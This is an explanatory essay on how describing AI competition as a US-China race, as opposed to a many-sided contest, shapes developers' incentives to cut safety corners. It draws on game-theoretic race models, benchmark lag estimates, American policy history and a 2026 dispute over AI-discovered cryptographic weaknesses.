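# "Beating China" or a Global Race: How the Framing of AI Competition Affects Risk

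## Two ways of describing the AI race

Competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the contest among companies, and increasingly among governments, to build and use the most capable AI systems. It grew out of university research and commerce, where people competed for publications, staff and customers. In the United States, politicians of both parties now often describe it as a race against China. The choice of description matters for safety because testing a system and fixing its faults takes time, and the time a developer believes it can spare depends on who it thinks is close behind and what it thinks would happen if that rival won.

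An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its makers adjust by training it on data. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds models at or near the highest current capability. Most American frontier developers sell access to their best models but keep the weights private, and such models are called closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence is a system far more capable than that. Cutting corners means spending less time or money on safety than a developer would if it had no rivals.

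### Two countries or many competitors

The two-country framing presents AI competition as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance". Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic minority leader, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects these and similar statements to dispute them.

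Speakers often combine the "beating China" framing with a national-security framing, which treats AI progress mainly as a question of state power and defence. Either framing can appear without the other. A chip exporter who talks of beating China may mean market share, and a European general may worry about AI weapons from half a dozen countries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth combined the two framings when he called military AI a race and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the aims its makers intend.

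The many-sided framing describes AI competition as a contest among many companies and states with different aims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunt version, that the actual race to AGI is among companies that are mostly American. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, stresses how much supply chains, researchers and open-source communities still cross borders. Arbel and Tokson add that the contest has no finish line because knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind.

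The two-country description leaves out the rivals a frontier developer faces most often, other companies in its own country, as well as the rest of the world. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) maps scientific collaboration and finds that Britain and Germany have close ties with American but not Chinese AI research, while a group of countries, many of them European, has close ties with both.

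The many-sided description also has gaps. Companies have no armies and cannot block chip exports, and losing customers to a competitor is different in kind from losing military superiority to a hostile state. AI capability is also very concentrated. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the world has many powers but model only two, because so much of the computing infrastructure and talent is in the United States and China.

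### Who competes in late 2026

The leading closed models come from a handful of American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counted four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025 and described the open-weight field as far more crowded. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot (maker of Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, maker of GLM) and Xiaomi, a phone company. The American companies Meta and Amazon also release open-weight models. A ranking for 1 September in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has four closed models at the top and four open-weight models directly below them.

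The rankings do not divide clearly by country. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that when the Chinese laboratory Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it overtook Meta and two Chinese competitors, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, on one widely used index, and also passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It remained behind another leading American company.

Most other states take part as buyers and regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls a jurisdiction an "AI middle power" if it hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models where they are developed, but its market or rules still influence what companies must demonstrate and how they deploy models.

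### How large the gaps are

A lead is how far ahead one developer or country is, in months. The usual way to measure it is to take a model's score on a set of tests and look up when a competitor first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index of general ability. The research group Epoch AI keeps its own index and collects the results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; for hacking skills it has a separate one, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

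| Source and date | Measure | Lag behind the best public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
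| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short single-skill tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, combined index | 6–7 months |

The estimates of three months and of six or seven months differ partly because they test different skills. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, by Raschka's count. It did much worse on cyber tasks in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which British and American government testers carried out that July. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Task length also matters. The open-weight models stalled partway through AISI's long simulation, which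 has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Some of the remaining difference comes from dates. Barry's figure is based on GLM-5.3, which was the best open-weight model for hacking in mid-October, before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If Raschka had used the date of Moonshot's announcement, 23 October, the lag would have been 52 days instead of 64.

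The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public questions.

These figures all compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they compare China with the United States only indirectly. They still seem a tolerable proxy, because China's closed models did not appear to be much better than its open-weight ones. In the data that Epoch AI published in May, Alibaba's best closed model scored 150.2 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

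Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, which no public index would show. If an American developer holds a model for four months before release and a Chinese developer holds its own for one, a three-month American lead in public is a six-month lead in private. If the holding times were reversed, the two would have reached the same level at the same time. Anyone who argues from "a three-month lead" is therefore assuming something about how long each side holds its models before release.

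### Why a careful developer might cut corners

A small example shows how rivalry alone can make developers less careful. Developers A and B are racing to build a system worth 10 to whoever finishes first and 0 to the other. A developer that cuts corners always beats a careful one, but its system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with 0. A careful developer never causes a disaster. If both are careful or both cut corners, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows the average results, with A's listed first.

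| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A cuts corners** | 7, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |

If B takes care, A gets 5 by taking care and 7 (a 70% chance of winning 10) by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by taking care and 3.5 by cutting corners. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 3.5 although both could have had 5, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 30%. A disaster would also cause losses for people outside the two companies, which the table doesn't include.

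When both competitors cut corners, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because cutting corners is each competitor's best choice, but leaves both worse off than if neither had done so.

The result depends on how bad losing is. Suppose each developer values the other's safe victory at 6 instead of 0, perhaps because the rival is a competent company under the same laws and everyone will benefit from the product.

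| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 8, 8 | 4.2, 7 |
| **A cuts corners** | 7, 4.2 | 5.6, 5.6 |

A developer now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (8 against 7), but still does better by cutting corners if its rival cuts corners (5.6 against 4.2). There are two Nash equilibria, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues find both patterns in their model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Under some conditions racing is the only stable outcome, and under others both states would rather pause together but fear that the rival will exploit the pause. In a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs, whereas in a problem of trust it can be enough to give each side good evidence about the other.

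### What the risk depends on

The only assumption that differs between the two tables is the enmity between the developers, which is how bad a developer thinks a rival's victory would be, on a scale from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity is 1 in the first table and 0.4 in the second. The number of rivals also matters, because each additional developer changes everyone's chance of finishing first, which changes both how much a developer can gain by rushing and how much it would lose in a disaster.

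The size of the lead also matters. The example assumed that a developer who takes care always loses the race, but one that is far enough ahead can take some care and still win. Roussel and colleagues find in their model that the pull towards racing is strongest when the competitors are nearly level. They also describe cases in which the leader would choose to pause and the competitor behind would use the pause to catch up.

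Writers disagree about how much the winner of an AI race would gain. Some expect the first superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take that prospect seriously but also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson think most of the gain would be temporary because competitors copy so quickly.

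Finally, risk depends on what rivals know and believe about each other. A government can count aircraft or missiles by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability is much harder to measure, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead. Their beliefs about the danger also affect risk. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a state races, based on surveys of researchers, and find that pausing becomes rational once states consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the prize.

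### How a description can change the risk

A framing can change beliefs about these quantities without changing the quantities themselves. The head of an American laboratory might expect that any loss would be to another American company, and value that outcome at 6. If this person comes to see the Chinese government as the rival to beat, and values its victory at 0, the second table becomes the first, and care is no longer worthwhile even against a careful competitor. The new belief may be more accurate, if a Chinese laboratory really is the closest rival and its victory would be that bad.

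A framing can also change the payoffs themselves, through policy. Suppose that in the first table a regulator imposes a penalty of 4 on any developer that cuts corners. Against a careful rival, care now yields 5 and cutting corners yields 3. Against a rival that cuts corners, care yields 0 and cutting corners yields –0.5. Care is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. An American regulator can impose that penalty on every American company but not on a Chinese one, and if only A faces it, B goes on cutting corners and wins.

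The same rule therefore looks like a solution when the competitors are American companies and like a handicap when the competitor is China. Senator Ted Cruz took the second view when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), such arguments limit regulation at home and reduce international initiatives to statements of principle. But limits on chip exports to China may lengthen the American lead, which would give the leading companies more room for care, provided that they use it that way.

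Beliefs and policy can also reinforce each other. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create such a dilemma where none existed, because each round of investment looks like hostile intent to the other side and is then taken as evidence that the race was real all along. This can only happen if the other state responds in kind, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is racing towards superintelligence.

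## How the contest with China entered AI policy

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described the contest, in a sponsored article in The Atlantic, as at least as consequential as the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the American government for billions of dollars, warning intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that the company would have to match. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch".

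Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for turning an issue into a matter of national survival. Werner (2024) explains in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that someone presents the issue as an existential threat, the people with power accept the description, and measures that were hard to justify become legitimate. The claim of an existential threat can therefore be used to justify very different measures, depending on who makes it and what they ask for.

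### From Senate testimony to chip controls

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, he argued, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The regulation under discussion concerned privacy, and the competitors he had in mind were other companies.

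The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how the same argument was used in disputes over antitrust law and data privacy, and in requests for state support for large-scale AI. The institute's later work lists it among the main arguments against a federal data protection law. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by 2023, though technology companies also had many other arguments and many lobbyists.

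Companies that sell to the armed forces cited China when asking for more government spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. Transformer describes the lobbying alongside the contracts, which suggests a connection, but the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

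The claim gained official backing from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. Many of its members were industry insiders, so much of what it recommended would benefit their own sector. The export controls are harder to explain by self-interest, because they close a market to American companies.

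The Biden administration imposed such controls in October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls grew partly out of safety concerns. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how people in Washington first looked for ways to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. During 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China, an authoritarian state which they feared might misuse the technology and gain a strategic advantage if it reached AGI first.

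According to Transformer's summary of its reporting, the magazine WIRED traced the key work to a small group. It included Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to humanity's survival at Oxford before working at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House advisers. Officials who fear what AI could do in China's hands, rather than in anyone's, have an obvious target for a trade rule, because a few companies in the United States and allied countries control the supply of the best chips.

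OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls, and officials then grew more concerned about AGI. Many came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. On those assumptions, delaying China by even a few months could matter a great deal. In January 2025, reporters at the news site Axios, quoted in Transformer, wrote that the administration calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Whether the controls lengthened the American lead is disputed.

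### DeepSeek R1 and a new meaning of winning

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

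The dates make it very unlikely that R1 caused the decision. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order, claiming that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. China's success gave the administration a better justification for the repeal after the fact, and may have made the old rules harder to bring back.

The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It called for the government to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI, above all for the Pentagon. In the consultation beforehand, companies had cited China in support of their own requests. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating China as a reason to build data centres, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data.

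The administration also changed what it meant by winning. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was close, and for David Sacks victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. If winning means gaining market share, selling chips to China can count toward it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for 15% of the revenue.

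At the same event, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the sales "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's head, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay restricted but wanted to spread American technology abroad. Phenomenal World (2025) partly attributes the change to American technology companies that could no longer increase their profits under the controls and were looking for customers overseas. Within three years, the aim of beating China had been used to justify both a ban on chip sales and a plan to resume some of them.

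### The campaigns against state safety laws

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the first American proposal to require companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That argument holds only if testing would make American developers lose a meaningful part of their lead, and if that loss would be worse than releasing models with faults the tests might have caught.

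The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. The campaign against the bill got the result it wanted, but Newsom's stated objection was to the bill's design and did not depend on competition with China.

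In 2025 the target widened to state laws in general. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The patchwork complaint is about the cost of obeying many different laws. One strict federal law would address that complaint without loosening any safety rule, but opponents can use "beating China" to argue against that law too.

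### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

By September 2026 some of the industry's leaders had changed their position. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He answered that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen.

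On Monday Trump went further. In posts quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls rogue AI concerns a 'sick conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Vice President JD Vance spoke of an arms race with China and said the companies' request for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The industry was not united either, as Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm.

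Trump cited China in refusing companies that asked for federal oversight of frontier developers, whereas in 2018 a company had cited China to persuade politicians not to regulate. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation unlikely while Congress remained divided.

The administration was nonetheless restraining some AI developers itself. Trump had signed an order on AI oversight in June. In the same series of posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. It also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects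 American ones, examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew. VandeHei likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". These are national-security restrictions, but neither report attributes them to competition with China.

### Code-breaking results and the case for secrecy

A dispute over cryptography in late 2026 shows more clearly how fear of China can lead to restraint. Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes seconds, but finding those two numbers from 3,233 takes longer. The widely used system RSA-2048 relies on a 617-digit number, which no publicly known method can factor on ordinary computers in any practical time. A large enough quantum computer could factor it, so standards agencies have approved post-quantum systems based on different mathematical problems.

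If someone finds a shortcut for such a calculation, everyone who relies on it has to switch to different mathematics, because there is no faulty code to correct. The switch can take years, and an adversary that has recorded old messages may be able to read them later. Publishing the shortcut therefore helps attackers immediately, while defenders benefit only slowly. But cryptographers trust a system because many people have publicly tried and failed to break it.

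AI laboratories at first followed the public tradition. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) detailed attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents, and on a weakened version of AES, the most common cipher for scrambling data. Neither attack affected systems in use. In late November the company published another result, which Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) describes as an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers.

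Other findings stayed private. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA issued its own notice the same day that called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

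The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA. VandeHei, who gave a similar account, said the NSA made the request because at least three companies, with Google the least involved, had told the government that they were progressing faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

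Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that it was unclear whether all the companies complied and that the NSA has since disputed the story. The claims about the request and its motive therefore depend on unnamed sources.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) answered in a joint public statement on 5 December. They confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause, and they argued for continuing the work by pointing out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

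For support they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before, she accepted that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

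Both positions take a foreign adversary seriously, but they differ over how it would get the method. Suppose replacing the vulnerable systems takes 18 months. If American laboratories continue their work and China steals a working method in month 6, China has 12 months to use it. If the laboratories pause and China needs until month 24 to find the method alone, the vulnerable systems will already have been replaced. But if Chinese researchers would find the method themselves in month 6, China has 12 months to use it either way, and the pause only keeps defenders from learning which systems to replace first.

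The best Chinese open-weight models trail public American ones by six or seven months on hacking skills, and the American findings came from models more advanced than the public ones. Pausing and guarding the work might therefore gain half a year or more. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and much of the internet will surely take longer. These figures suggest that keeping existing results secret is worthwhile. The case for stopping new research is weaker, because a pause of that length would probably end before the switch was complete.

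The secrecy also prevents outside experts from judging how serious the weaknesses are, because the joint statement names no affected algorithm. By contrast, anyone can examine the attacks that Anthropic published in July. The reported request covered only one line of research and would not have slowed the development of more capable models, a step Trump had refused to take in September.

### Profit and conviction

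Critics charge that companies promote the race with China because it is profitable, and they have good evidence. OpenAI cited national security in arguing that it should be allowed to train on copyrighted material, though the two are only loosely related. Firms also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry, each in line with its business. Nvidia sells chips and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", while Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, wants chip export controls tightened. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 urging a huge build-out of computing power to beat China. He then started an investment fund that holds stakes in energy, chip and data-centre companies and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

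Profit is a weaker explanation for what officials did. The 2022 export controls cost American chipmakers sales, and several of the people behind them had worked on catastrophic risk or national security for years. Transformer is very critical of the framing but acknowledges that some of its advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

Werner, another critic, sees a deep conviction in the early writings of both Amodei and Altman that the winner takes all and that an adversary might win. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agrees about Amodei but thinks Altman and Zuckerberg see the race mainly as an economic one, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). The evidence on Altman supports both readings, since his 2017 warning to intelligence officials came with a request for money.

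Profit motives and sincere belief in a Chinese threat also reinforce each other. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That only works if enough of the audience believes in the threat. Officials may hear about it so often partly because lobbyists gain from raising it, and may still sincerely believe in it.

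People on several sides of the argument also receive funding. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded think tanks that shaped Biden's policy and once gave OpenAI $30 million. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses the funding.

### Policy without the framing

Nobody can observe what American policy would have been if politicians had never spoken of a race with China. The European Union, which passed a broad AI law in 2024, is a poor comparison because it has few frontier developers to protect. For some policies, though, there is indirect evidence. The NSA would probably have worried about code-breaking research whoever the adversary was, since around 1980, when the rival was the Soviet Union, it pressed academic cryptographers to let it review their papers before publication.

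The chip controls depend most clearly on the framing, since there would have been no reason to single out China without a fear of it in particular. The link to looser safety rules is less certain. Companies resisted privacy and safety laws for ordinary commercial reasons, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order before R1 existed, and Newsom gave another reason for vetoing SB 1047. The framing may still have changed some of these decisions, because a legislator who would ignore a company's complaint about costs might listen to a warning about China. Showing that it did would require knowing what persuaded particular officials in private, and the public record consists mostly of statements that they and the lobbyists chose to make publicly.

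## Hostility and the number of rivals in the basic race model

A mathematical model can show how much more dangerous a simplified race becomes when the competitors grow more hostile, which speeches and lobbying records cannot. Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Its model represents hostility and the number of competitors separately, and the two-country and many-sided framings differ on both.

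### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

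A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

The maximum capability μ determines how much skipping precautions helps a team compared with being more capable. If μ is 1, a team that skips all precautions gains as much as the full difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 5, it gains only a fifth of that difference, so a strong team can usually be careful and still win.

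Enmity is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster, so it depends on how bad people think a disaster would be as well as on what they think of the rival. Suppose a government values winning at 10, a rival's victory at 0 and a disaster at −40. The rival's victory is 10 worse than winning and a disaster is 50 worse, so the government's enmity is 10/50, or 0.2. If it thought a disaster was only as bad as the rival's victory, its enmity would be 1. Officials who come to think an AI disaster would be worse therefore feel less pressure to race, even if their opinion of China stays the same. This fits the finding of Roussel and colleagues, who treat the harm from a catastrophe as a separate quantity.

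*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why a rival's victory can look harmful. The first is that the competitors may already be enemies. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain instead of Germany. The second is that the technology may matter a great deal. Losing a race for a slightly better tank does little harm, even against a bitter enemy. Talk of a race with China can raise enmity in both ways, by making China seem more threatening or by making the first AGI seem more decisive.

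### When no team knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues start with teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Such teams have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

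Suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. At safety level s, winning is worth s on average and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. The team pays for the shortcut only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

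s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is 1 − s, or 1 − μ/(en), when μ is below en. If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the probability is zero.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start at complete safety. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 from a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, so both teams do it. Neither is then more likely to win than before, and both face the same choice again. The gain shrinks as safety falls, because winning with a dangerous system is worth less. At s = 0.5 it no longer exceeds the loss, so the teams stop there, with a 50% chance of disaster.

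A shortcut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals the team has. But extra rivals lower the expected harm from the shortcut, because only the winner's system can cause a disaster in this model. A team with four rivals will probably lose, and then its own carelessness does no harm.

Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so a change in one can exactly offset a change in the other. With μ = 1, two teams at e = 1 face a 50% risk of disaster, and so do five teams at e = 0.4. For five teams, the risk is 80% at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.2. A five-team race is therefore safer than a two-team race only if its enmity is less than 40% as high.

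The number n counts the teams that compete, and describing the race differently does not change it. Suppose five developers with an enmity of 0.4 become convinced that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Their enmity rises to 1, and the risk rises from 50% to 80%. The two-country framing could reduce the number of teams only through policy, for instance if each government merged its companies into one national project. Two such projects with an enmity of 1 would face a risk of 50%, the same as the five companies did at the start. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they also recommend building trust between nations, and a merger that comes with more hostility may not lower the risk.

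### Two hostile blocs

An American company probably fears another American company's victory less than a Chinese company's. Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but their derivation extends easily to unequal enmities, a case their paper does not cover. When a team lowers its safety, its chance of winning rises and each rival's chance falls by the same amount, so the relevant enmity is the team's average towards its rivals. The same formula applies with this average, as long as every team faces the same mix of rivals.

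Suppose two American and two Chinese teams compete, with μ = 1, and each team has an enmity of 0.3 towards its domestic rival and 1 towards each foreign team. Each team's average enmity is (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.77, and the risk is 1 − 1/(4 × 0.77), or 67%. If enmity towards foreign teams fell to 0.3, the risk would be 17%.

Better relations between teams in the same country reduce the risk much less than better relations between countries, because each team has two foreign rivals and only one domestic one. A common enemy might bring companies in the same country closer together, but even if enmity between them fell to zero, the risk would still be 62.5%. Merging the two teams in each country would reduce the risk to 50%.

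Companies could also lower their enmity by contract. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a "windfall clause" to the model, under which every company promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad for a company, because some of the winner's profits go to causes it cares about. Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 pledge half of the prize to causes that each much prefers to a rival's victory (an enmity of only 0.2). By the paper's formulas, their effective enmity towards each other falls to 0.56, and with μ = 1 the risk drops from 50% to 10%.

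In this example, the companies would have good reason to sign, since each expects more from a probably safe race for half the prize than from a dangerous race for all of it. But the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. Such an agreement also suits companies better than governments, because a country that fears military domination gains little from a share of the profits.

### What the teams know about each other

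The results change if each team knows its own capability, x, but not those of its rivals. Strong teams can then be careful, while weak ones take risks. Armstrong and colleagues show that each team chooses a safety level of x/K, capped at 1, where K = e(n − 1) + 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1. The probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is below K, and (K/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1) otherwise.

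If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. The leader can raise its safety level, s, until the runner-up would do better by undercutting it than by accepting defeat. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, while accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 at e = 1 and 0.5 at e = 0.4. If the two strongest teams are level, they take no precautions.

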